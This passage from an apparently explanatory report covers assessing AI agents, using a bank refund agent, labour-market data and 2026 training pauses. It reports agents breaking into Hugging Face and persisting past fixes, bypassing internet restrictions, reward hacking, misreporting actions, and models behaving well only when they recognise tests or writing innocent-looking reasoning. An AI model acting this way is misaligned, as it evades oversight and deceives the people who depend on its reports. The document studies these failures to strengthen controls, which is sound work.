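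A model that recognises some of its tests could break the rules more often in situations it takes to be real than its measured rate. If it recognises a share *r* of its tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks the rules at a rate *q* whenever it takes the situation to be real, its measured rate is (1 − *r*) × *q*. On these assumptions, if Mythos 5.2 recognised half of the sandbox tests, its measured 3.1% would mean a rate of 6.2% in situations it took to be real. If it recognised 92% of them, that rate would be about 39%, the same as Mythos 5's measured rate.

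Test recognition probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 expressed suspicion less often and had a rate of only 3.3%, which suggests that Anthropic's training changed the behaviour. But this argument relies on what the models wrote, and a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

Tests can also overstate the risk. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises the systems around it. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. OpenAI also found that its automatic review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions in July. These findings are more reassuring for ChatGPT users than for the bank, whose vendor may not have equivalent protections.

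Assessors can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI used this reasoning to review millions of past runs, and could reconstruct why an agent had looked for answers on Hugging Face. But models learn to produce this reasoning through training, and it may leave out a consideration that affected the action. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning while behaving just as badly.

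A model's reports to users are no more reliable, as the GPT-6.1 Astra tests showed, so an assessor should compare what a model writes with an independent record of its actions. The bank can do this easily because its payment system records every refund, whatever the agent tells the customer.

### Safety cases

No single test can settle the question, so a developer can combine its evidence in an argument called a safety case, which Google DeepMind requires at its main capability thresholds. The developer starts with the claim that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

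Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August works in much the same way. Its argument that misalignment risk is low rests mainly on these claims:

- the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly;
- the misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm;
- severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely;
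- severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations, also unnoticed, has a low expected harm;
- safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the kind that appears only in certain situations;
- Anthropic has considered enough of the ways that harm could happen.

This format is useful because a critic can challenge a particular claim. For example, someone who thinks the models have become good at hiding their actions knows which claim to dispute and can work out which others depend on it.

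The biggest weakness is that the claims may fail together. Suppose a catastrophe requires three protections to fail, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If there is also a 2% chance that the model is much better at deception than anyone realises, which would defeat all three, the total rises to about 2.1%, which is 21 times as high. Anthropic lists several such possibilities among the report's limitations, including that the model may have stronger covert abilities, and recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

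A safety case can also depend on a safeguard that isn't working. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a security perspective, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. Any argument that relied on those classifiers during that period was weaker than it looked.

The argument also covers only a stated setting and period. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi says the August report covers events up to 15 July, and he thinks a month is now a long delay. He also finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so. Without such a review, the people who argue that the system is safe also decide whether their argument is good enough.

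### The bank's agent

The bank can write a much smaller safety case for its refund agent. It can't examine the model's internals, but it controls what the agent can do, which is probably the more important part of its assessment.

**Permissions.** The head of payments should list everything the agent's login allows, whatever its instructions say. An instruction not to change contact details is only a request to the model, and the agent might ignore it. If the login has no such permission, the agent would first have to break into another system. The list might look like this:

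| What the agent could do | Can the bank undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Refund up to $200 | Usually, if the money is still in the account | The payment system enforces the limit for each dispute |
| Show account records | No, once the wrong person has seen them | Access only to the account of the customer who has logged in |
| Promise a refund in writing | Not without a complaint | Fixed wording that the agent can't alter |
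| Change contact details | Yes, but a thief may already have used the new ones | Remove the permission |
| Close an account | Partly, after some disruption | Staff approval |

The bank should generally let the agent act alone only where the bank can easily undo the action. Showing records is an exception because the agent needs them to answer questions, so the bank has to restrict whose records the agent can open.

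The agent also needs its own login. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one credential for an internal service, and OpenAI stopped giving that credential to new runs after the July compromise. With separate logins, the bank can see which agent took an action and shut one off without stopping the others.

**Spending limits.** A $200 limit on each payment would not have stopped the agent from splitting the $600 refund. The payment system has to add up all the payments for the same dispute. The bank's cap of $20,000 a day then limits the damage from failures that nobody has anticipated:

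largest loss in refunds = daily cap × days until someone notices

The bank could lose about $20,000 before anyone notices a fault if staff compare refunds with approved disputes every night, or $600,000 if they do it once a month. More frequent checks may therefore be cheaper than a lower cap.

OpenAI identified impossible tasks as one cause of the Hugging Face break-in, along with the models' persistence and messages from other agents. The bank's tests should therefore include requests that the agent can't properly fulfil, such as a $350 refund when no manager is available or a complaint about an account it can't open. The agent passes if it explains the problem and hands the customer to staff, and fails if it finds another way to pay or claims to have done something it hasn't.

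To make it harder for the agent to recognise a test, the bank can also run the agent on copies of real requests while staff make the actual decisions. The agent would receive the same information as in real work, but the bank would block any payments it tried to make. After launch, the bank can compare test results with real use. If the agent tries to exceed its authority in 2 of every 1,000 test chats but 9 of every 1,000 real ones, the tests are too easy or too recognisable, and the bank should stop relying on them.

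The bank should keep incident records that cover attempts its controls blocked as well as those that succeeded. OpenAI's first warning was a failed attempt in May. Each entry should give the request, what the agent tried to do, what it told the customer, what stopped it, if anything, and which version of the model was running. It should also say who decided whether to keep the agent running, and why. OpenAI's staff noticed important signs in May and June, but the people able to act on them did not connect them. One person at the bank should therefore read all the entries, including those from the vendor and the fraud team.

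**Conditions for withdrawal.** The bank should decide in advance what would make it restrict or withdraw the agent, because a manager with a queue of waiting customers will be tempted to leave it running. The conditions might be:

- Suspend refunds if the agent pays more than the limit for a dispute, or if its false reports to customers exceed a set rate.
- Suspend refunds if the vendor changes the model without notice.
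- Withdraw the agent completely if it opens another customer's records, tries to alter its own permissions or logs, or keeps acting after staff tell it to stop.

The payment system should apply the first condition automatically where it can. Mint reports that when an OpenAI agent bypassed an internet restriction on 20 September, monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the training run. OpenAI's response was far faster than in July, but the bank's agent could reach its daily cap in less time. The bank should also practise the shutdown, including at night, and confirm that the agent's login no longer works anywhere. It also needs enough trained staff to handle refunds without the agent, so it should consult the head of payments before cutting that team.

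### The view that these are ordinary failures

Some security specialists see nothing fundamentally new in these incidents. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. On this view, a company gave powerful software too much access and ignored the alarms, and calling this "misalignment" makes a familiar mistake sound mysterious.

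OpenAI might well have prevented the break-in if it had stopped the tests on 27 June and found out how the agents were communicating. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". It was working out what it could do, and it behaved fairly cautiously.

Poor security doesn't explain why the agents kept trying to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another way. Fixing a flaw in ordinary software usually ends the problem, but these agents went on looking for new flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. The incident probably started because of this misalignment and went as far as it did because of the security failures.

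If the ordinary view is right, a company can assess agents with the methods it already uses for other software and for staff with access to money. It can limit permissions, fix flaws and watch the logs. It has little reason to test for deception or to suspect that an agent behaves differently when tested, so a long series of tests without failures gives a reasonable estimate of the failure rate. If the view is wrong, the company also has to vary its tests, disregard the agent's own account of what it did, and retest the agent after every fix.

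Most of the bank's controls are the same under either view. A limit in the payment system works against a software fault, a thief and a misaligned agent. The views differ in what to check after an incident. Once the payment system adds up all the refunds for one dispute, an assessor who takes the ordinary view would consider the $600 case closed, while one who suspects misalignment would also check whether the agent now records one complaint as three separate disputes. That check might take an afternoon, so the bank should do it even if it thinks the ordinary view is probably right.

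## Assessing economic disruption

An AI agent can cause economic disruption while working as its owner intended. If the bank's refund agent answers honestly, resists fraudsters and never exceeds its limits, the bank will probably need fewer service staff. The assessor can't find out how many fewer by testing the agent and needs staffing records instead. Some effects show up only in data that no single company holds. Few companies seem to have started assessing economic disruption, since only three of the largest 100 publicly acknowledged inequality or unemployment as an AI risk.

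It helps to separate three groups of workers, because companies know very different amounts about each.

| Workers affected | What a deployer can measure | What a developer can measure | What needs outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own | Jobs, vacancies, hours, pay and departures | The same, for its own staff | Whether people who leave find comparable work |
| Customers' and suppliers' | Hours of work it buys from suppliers | Which tasks customers give its model | Whether those companies cut, moved or added jobs |
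| Everyone in the economy | Almost nothing | Use of its own models, by occupation | Employment, pay and unemployment over time |

Suppose the bank also pays an outside call centre for 500,000 hours of work a year, and the agent lets it cut that by 30%. The bank knows it is buying 150,000 fewer hours, the equivalent of roughly 80 full-time jobs, but only the call centre knows whether it dismissed the workers or moved them to another client.

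Economy-wide data are patchy too. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) uses payroll records, job adverts, layoff counts and official statistics from several countries, and does not adjust them to a common standard.

### What the labour-market data show

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP. Their main sample follows firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million full-time American workers, month by month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models.

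Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap by the same measure was 15%.

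Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and the researchers found no evidence of widespread job loss. Companies mostly hired fewer young people into exposed jobs and did not dismiss more of them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. Education is the biggest complication. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education may be an alternative explanation, or AI may be replacing the kind of work that young graduates do. Some of the divergence also began before ChatGPT,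 and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers add that estimates which account for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices.

Remote work is the main competing explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Managers find it harder to train and supervise new employees they rarely see, so companies may prefer experienced ones. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in four English-speaking countries from 2017 to 2025. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two measures. When the researchers analyzed each measure separately, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage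 points in the junior share of new hires. When they included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often undetectable.

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from unemployment data. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in 2017–19 and 3.7% in 2022–25. Emanuel and two other economists estimate that remote work explains 64% of the increase up to 2024.

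Neither study settles the matter. The 64% estimate covers a period that ends before the most recent growth in the Stanford gap, and Lambert and Schindler explicitly do not rule out strong effects from AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work to the payroll data, the difference between the most and least exposed jobs fell only from 18 points to 15. Part of the disagreement may arise because one team measured the number of young people employed and the other measured the junior share of new hires. AI and remote work could also both be contributing. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, before ChatGPT, but argues that remote work turned routine office tasks into a form that machines could read.

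In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) tested whether unemployment jumped in June, July and August 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They used the US government's monthly household survey and compared these months with earlier summers, because unemployment in this group always rises after graduation. They found no spike and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking made the measured rate nearly two percentage points higher, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

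This result is compatible with the payroll study. A graduate who wanted to work in a bank but works in a café is outside the exposed occupations, but she isn't unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, gives this reading some support. For new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects, it reports a 5-percentage-point fall in initial employment and a 13% fall in earnings, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

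A company therefore can't multiply its headcount by 19% to estimate the jobs it will cut, but it can use the evidence to decide where to look. An assessor who counts only dismissals will probably miss most of the effect on young people. This matters particularly to the bank because customer service is one of two occupations that SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, uses to illustrate the difference between younger and older workers.

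### What developers publish about use

A few developers publish data on the work people do with their models. The best-known series, Anthropic's Economic Index, uses software to assign each conversation to a task, then to the occupation that usually performs it. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) also sorted conversations by what they produced and rated how much the user left to the model's judgement.

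Economists use the index because it distinguishes between automation, where the model does the task, and use that helps a person do it. In the payroll study, young people's employment fell mainly in occupations where automation was common. In an earlier edition of the index, Anthropic reported in 2025 that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of use on its chat site. Claude therefore probably affects jobs more when businesses build it into their own software than when people use it the same amount on the chat site.

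The index can't identify who is using Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents to a linked survey, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, which suggests that managers mostly use Claude for other kinds of work. The index also excludes other companies' models. Most importantly, Anthropic can see that a customer has automated refund requests, but not whether that customer then dismissed anyone, hired fewer people or answered more complaints.

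The survey covered about 9,700 regular users. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. Early-career workers were the most worried about losing their jobs. However, the respondents are far from typical, since about 30% work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of American employees.

A developer can study its own workforce much more closely. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that junior jobs had become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per employee rose for code, sales and contracts, but even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Few companies use AI as heavily as Anthropic, so these findings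 reveal little about the average employer. Other companies could still use the same method, because they already have most of the records it requires.

Developers also model the whole economy. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* lets a reader enter assumptions about how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it, then shows a possible American economy in 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range even when AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Job prospects and pay for knowledge workers worsen only in scenarios with faster growth than any in history. A government could use such a model to plan for several futures, but the bank would learn very little from it about its own staff.

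### The bank's staffing calculation

A deployer can use four numbers to estimate how AI agents will affect its own jobs. Suppose a bank has 10,000 customer service staff and plans to use AI agents throughout its service work. Over the next year, it expects demand for service to rise by 10%, AI agents to take over 30% of the work, and 12% of staff to leave voluntarily.

staff needed = 10,000 × 1.10 × 0.70 = 7,700

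staff remaining = 10,000 × 0.88 = 8,800

The bank will have 1,100 more people than it needs and will have to dismiss them or move them to other work. It will also have no reason to hire anyone at entry level. Under the same assumptions, the smaller bank with 600 service staff will need 462 and have 528 remaining, a surplus of 66.

The 1,100 jobs are only a third of the 3,300 that the agents remove. Without agents, the larger bank would have needed 11,000 people, and it would have filled the other 2,200 jobs by hiring to replace leavers and meet demand.

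*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) shows the same mechanism in a simulated labour market that began with 250 jobs. When AI workers cost 70% of a human wage, their arrival reduced human employment by 12.2 workers. When the researchers banned dismissals, human employment still fell by 5.0 workers, because AI workers filled job openings. These figures come from a model and don't measure the size of the effect in a real economy.

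The bank's result is very sensitive to its assumptions, so the assessor should vary them one at a time.

| Assumption changed | Staff needed | Staff remaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,700 | 8,800 | 1,100 too many |
| Agents take over 15% of the work | 9,350 | 8,800 | 550 to hire |
| Agents take over 20% | 8,800 | 8,800 | No surplus |
| Agents take over 50% | 5,500 | 8,800 | 3,300 too many |
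| Demand doesn't rise | 7,000 | 8,800 | 1,800 too many |
| Demand rises by 25% | 8,750 | 8,800 | 50 too many |
| 8% of staff leave | 7,700 | 9,200 | 1,500 too many |
| 25% of staff leave | 7,700 | 7,500 | 200 to hire |
| The change takes two years | 7,700 | 7,744 | 44 too many |

The last row assumes that demand rises by 10% over the two years together and that 12% of staff leave in each.

The 30% is the figure the bank is most likely to get wrong. A vendor may report that its agent handles 30% of chats, but the agent will tend to handle the short ones. If those chats take half as long as the average, the agent has taken over only 15% of the work, and the bank should be hiring. The bank also has to subtract from the work saved the time staff spend checking flagged refunds and correcting the agent's mistakes, and it needs people who can take over if it withdraws the agent. Partnership on AI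 reports that several companies that laid off workers because of AI had to rush to rehire when the systems proved unreliable.

Demand could also grow more than the bank expects, because customers who would never wait on the phone may start using the chat. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) notes that a firm can respond to AI by keeping its junior teams and doing more or better work. It also cites a customer-support study in which an AI assistant helped novices far more than experienced staff. If that holds at the bank, new recruits will become useful sooner, which is a reason to keep hiring some.

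The bank should check that the departure rate in its old records still holds before using it. In the American payroll data, people have been leaving jobs less often since 2022. Staff may also stay longer when few other employers are hiring, which would make the surplus larger just when dismissed workers would have the most trouble finding another job.

The calculation covers the number of jobs but not their quality. If AI agents answer all the easy questions, the remaining 7,700 people may spend the whole day with angry customers. The bank can compare sickness absence, pay, notice of shifts and stated reasons for leaving, before and after the launch. It should do this by team, because an average for the whole bank could hide one badly affected call centre.

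### Tools, reports and notices

The bank could use several existing instruments for this assessment, but none of them would capture all 3,300 jobs.

Partnership on AI's Job Impact Assessment Tool comes closest to a ready-made questionnaire. It is part of the organisation's 2023 *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity*, and both developers and deployers can use it. Users look for signs of benefit and risk, such as a system that removes a job's main tasks or shifts work to lower-paid people. The tool is voluntary and has no pass mark. It also doesn't produce a headcount, so the bank would have to calculate that itself.

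EU law requires sustainability reporting, but changes agreed in December 2025 narrowed the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. Where they judge the subjects to be material, these companies must report on their own workforce, including headcount and staff turnover, and on workers in their supply chains. The standards have no separate line for jobs that AI has replaced. Readers would see the larger bank's service staff fall from 10,000 to 7,700 only if the bank broke down its headcount by department, and the figures still wouldn't show the reason for the fall.

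In the United States, employers with at least 100 workers must generally give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In March 2025, New York State added a question to its own notice form about whether automation, including AI, contributed to the layoffs. The idea is sensible, but the answer depends on how managers explain their decision. A bank that installs AI agents in January and cuts staff in June to "reduce costs" could sincerely answer no. If the form asked whether the company had introduced AI into those workers' tasks in the past year, the answer would be easier for others to check.

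Layoff notices also leave out people who were never hired. At most, they would show the larger bank's 1,100 surplus staff. If the bank spread the cuts over 30 sites, with about 37 people at each, most sites would fall below the federal minimum of 50 layoffs and might not require notice. A bill introduced in the US Senate in November 2025 would require large companies to report every quarter both AI-related layoffs and positions they left unfilled because of AI.

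Consultation happens earlier, when workers can still influence the plan. EU law requires many employers with 50 or more staff to consult workers' representatives on decisions likely to change the organisation of work substantially, and imposes further duties before collective redundancies. The AI Act also requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system at work, but a refund agent isn't high-risk. American employers have no general duty to consult staff who don't belong to a union. The bank has practical reasons to consult anyway, because service staff know which chats take five minutes and which take an hour, and could correct the 30% figure before the bank acts on it. They will be more candid if the bank has promised not to dismiss the people who help.

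In 2026, California lawmakers again considered banning firing decisions made by AI alone, after the governor vetoed an earlier bill in October 2025. Employers there should check the final text and start date. Such a ban would protect a worker from being fired because of a faulty score, but it would do almost nothing about the bank's 1,100 surplus jobs, because human managers would decide to cut them.

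### Whether this is a job for governments

A company can object that it doesn't cause economy-wide disruption and can't prevent it. If the larger bank kept 1,100 unneeded staff indefinitely, a rival with lower costs might take its customers, and the jobs would be lost anyway. Governments are responsible for unemployment benefits, public training and taxes, and they can spread the cost over everyone who gains from AI.

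Much of this objection is right, but it justifies narrowing the assessment, not skipping it. One bank can't reasonably be held responsible for the national unemployment rate, and it has no way to estimate its share. But even if national employment holds steady, 1,100 jobs are more than 5% of employment in a town with 20,000 workers. The bank's staff are also exposed to the risk without being able to choose how quickly the bank introduces agents. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch between exposure and control a form of moral hazard.

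Governments also need information that only companies hold. Economists still disagree about AI and remote work partly because many of their studies infer AI use from people's occupations. Companies know when they introduced an AI agent, which tasks it took over, how many junior posts they planned and how many they filled, and which teams work from home. If a few hundred large employers gave this information to a statistical agency in confidence, researchers could compare teams that adopted AI with teams that did not. This wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the companies that adopt AI first may differ in other ways, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now.

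The bank can also give notice well before the law requires it. When it signs the vendor's contract, perhaps a year before the first dismissal, it will know how many employees it is likely not to need. Someone who learns in January that her team will shrink by December can retrain or apply elsewhere while still being paid. The bank's best staff may leave first, so it may need to offer a bonus to those it wants to keep.

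The bank has most control over timing. Suppose each service employee costs $50,000 a year. If the bank kept its 1,100 surplus staff for a second year and let departures reduce the number, it would have an average surplus of about 570 people. That would cost about $29 million, less any savings in redundancy pay, and would avoid nearly all the dismissals. Because of the agents, the bank needs 3,300 fewer employees, which saves it $165 million a year before it pays for the agents. It may still decide against the slower plan, but its managers should see both figures before they choose.

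A slower plan is worse for applicants, because entry hiring stops for two years instead of one. If the bank keeps 200 entry-level places open each year, it has to move or dismiss more current staff, or slow down further, to make room for the recruits. A transition plan should state how the bank has divided the loss between applicants and current staff, how many staff it will retrain for named vacancies, and how many of last year's retrained staff are still in the jobs they retrained for.

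## Responsibility and authority inside the company

The bank's head of human resources can calculate that the refund agent will leave 66 people without work, but she probably can't delay its launch. The bank's register lists her as the owner of the job-loss risk, while the technology team buys the agent and the head of customer service decides when to switch it on. Her assessment can change the decision only if she can get the facts, get help from people who understand them and delay the launch, and someone else also has to check her work.

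Many companies have decided who is responsible for AI without giving that person much power. ITPro's *UK firms sharpen AI governance focus* reports on a KPMG survey in which 39% of British organisations made a named executive responsible for AI decisions, and another 25% gave the job to the chief executive or executive committee. IBM surveyed 1,667 senior AI leaders, including 100 in Britain. ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance* reports that only 16% of the British group had full authority over AI investment, and one in ten had total control over workforce strategy. With so few British respondents, the 16% could be several points too high or too low. Few executives in any field have full authority over spending.

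IBM also identified the 20% of leaders worldwide whose AI projects produced the best results. They were almost four times as likely as the others to be able to adjust or pause a running system without major disruption. This ability may have improved their results, but well-run companies may be better both at controlling AI systems and at getting results from them.

### Four roles in the EU code

Commitment 8 of the EU's code for general-purpose models (text in *AI Act Documents*) divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in a bank.

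| Role | What the holder does | Who holds it at a developer | Equivalent in a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervises how the company assesses and reduces risks | A board committee, such as the risk or audit committee | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them | Business units |
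| Support and monitoring | Carries out risk assessments and monitors how the company manages risks | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Risk function |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Internal audit |

A developer that follows this arrangement can presume it has met this part of the commitment. It can divide the work differently if that suits its structure.

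The board and senior executives must also oversee the resources for each role: staff, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge. A chief risk officer without computing power can't rerun a test whose result she doubts. An internal auditor who receives only a summary can check that a test took place, but not whether someone left out bad results.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, interprets the commitment and turns it into priorities for developers. It concentrates on the four roles, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and includes a detailed checklist for them. It applies the usual methods of legal interpretation, including the EU principle that a rule should have practical effect. Under that principle, a developer that appointed a chief risk officer but withheld test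 results from her would probably not meet the commitment.

The commitment covers roles, resources and a "healthy risk culture", and the European Commission also relates all three to best practices in other safety-critical industries. The code lists signs of a healthy culture, including staff who can challenge decisions, internal reports that lead to action, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking.

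Commitment 8 does not give the chief risk officer a veto. Another part of the code allows a developer to proceed only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and may have to restrict or withdraw it. But the developer chooses who decides whether the risks are acceptable. If it chooses the head of product, the chief risk officer can only try to persuade that person.

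### How banks divide the work

Banks have long used a similar arrangement, called the three lines model. Business units take risks and manage them day to day. A separate risk function sets limits, monitors the business units and challenges their decisions. Internal audit checks the work of both and reports to the board.

For the refund agent, the head of customer service would be responsible for the decision to use it, the chief risk officer would challenge the assessment, and internal audit would check whether the refund limits work. The head of human resources would still need a formal role in the decision. The bank could require her to approve a staffing plan before launch.

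A bank's business units usually assess their own risks first, and the risk function then challenges the result. Under the code, the same executive is responsible for monitoring and for conducting the assessments. This keeps the assessments away from the product team, but it leaves fewer people to challenge them. A developer could compensate by having a different team repeat the most important tests.

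Many banks had adopted the three lines model before the 2008 financial crisis and still took ruinous risks. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the model had given banks a false sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in revenue. An AI company that creates these roles without giving the staff that status can expect the same result.

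### The power to delay

The bank should work out how much a delay would cost before debating one. It would need 660 service staff next year without the agent and 462 with it. At $50,000 each, the 198 extra jobs would cost $9.9 million a year, so each week of delay would cost up to $190,000.

Suppose testers find that the agent sometimes opens the wrong customer's records, and the vendor needs two weeks to fix it. Waiting would cost up to $380,000. If launching without the fix carries a 10% chance of a leak that costs the bank $5 million, the expected loss is $500,000. The bank should wait, even without counting the harm to customers. But a head of customer service with a $20,000 bonus for launching by March would lose the bonus by waiting, and would pay none of the $5 million.

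The bank could therefore let the chief risk officer delay any launch for up to 30 days. Only the chief executive could overrule her, in writing, with a copy to the board's risk committee. A permanent veto might make her too cautious, because she would take the blame for a leak but get little credit for faster refunds.

Stopping the agent should be much easier than restarting it. Any trained supervisor should be able to suspend refunds at once, since a mistaken suspension only makes customers wait a few hours. Restarting refunds should require approval from both the head of payments and the chief risk officer.

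### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, in several cases after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. A training environment is such a task together with its tools and scoring. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

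| Company and time | Trigger | What stopped | Conditions for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview | Training went back three days to an earlier version | Changes to the training environments |
| Anthropic, April | Flawed environments appeared faster than staff could fix them | Changes to training environments, for about a month | Repairs and a new review of each repaired environment |
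| OpenAI, July | Hugging Face break-in | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A check of each kind of work under tighter isolation |
| OpenAI, August | The break-in, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models; higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Real-time monitoring, and new rules for outside testers |

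None of these decisions stopped all development. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, but continued smaller-scale training and evaluation to see how its models behaved. It moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. OpenAI reports that it restarted the large run on 28 August, after setting higher safety and security standards for the training environment. Anthropic paused its internal hacking tests only briefly. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments remained on hold pending a manual review or a better monitoring tool.

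Neither company has said which person or committee ordered the pauses. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly defended the slowdown, writing that the company had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). His defense suggests that he approved the slowdown, but it doesn't show who proposed it or whether anyone could have imposed it against his wishes. At Anthropic, the security team directed a company-wide effort that began in April and took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

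This is good evidence that Anthropic's security staff could interrupt commercial work before a public incident. But the effort missed the tests that other organisations ran for Anthropic, where the break-ins disclosed in July happened.

In June, on-call staff at OpenAI let a hacking test continue after an alert. OpenAI has since written a clearer rule for individual alerts. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are to pause the run immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

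The rule may be hard to follow in practice. In September, OpenAI's staff still took more than two hours to stop a run after an alert. Staff can also dismiss a real problem as a false alarm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had done this with some flawed training environments, which then stayed in use too long, so someone should recheck a sample of the alerts that staff dismiss.

A pause is also easy to miss from outside the company. In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. It had probably already paused some training environments by then, but disclosed this only on 31 August. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026) that it had wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. The two statements are compatible, since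 pausing some environments is much narrower than pausing a model, but a customer who read only the first would have got the wrong impression.

The bank can learn most from a smaller case. OpenAI gave a few staff monitored access to a model that could work alone for very long periods, and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, built new tests from that behaviour, improved the model and its safeguards, then restored access under monitoring. The bank could run its pilot the same way, because pausing an agent that serves a few thousand customers is far less disruptive than pausing one that serves 2 million.

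### What a deployer needs from its supplier

The bank can't make good use of its power to stop the agent if it doesn't know that the agent has changed. Suppliers often can't or won't answer a deployer's questions, so the bank should write its needs into the contract before signing, because it loses most of its bargaining power afterward.

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) assigns each risk task to whoever has the information or ability to act on it. It therefore calls for developers to give downstream companies the information they need, and for those companies to ask for more when it is insufficient.

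European rules partly support such requests. Under the transparency chapter of the EU code, developers must share relevant documentation on request with companies that build on their models, generally within 14 days, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. The vendor is an integrator, so it can ask the developer for documentation. The bank does not build on the model, so it is a deployer and needs a contract that requires the vendor to request the documentation and pass it on.

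The bank could ask for these terms:

| Term | What the vendor must provide | How the bank would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | Results for the exact version in use, with the safeguards, method and number of runs | To decide what to test again |
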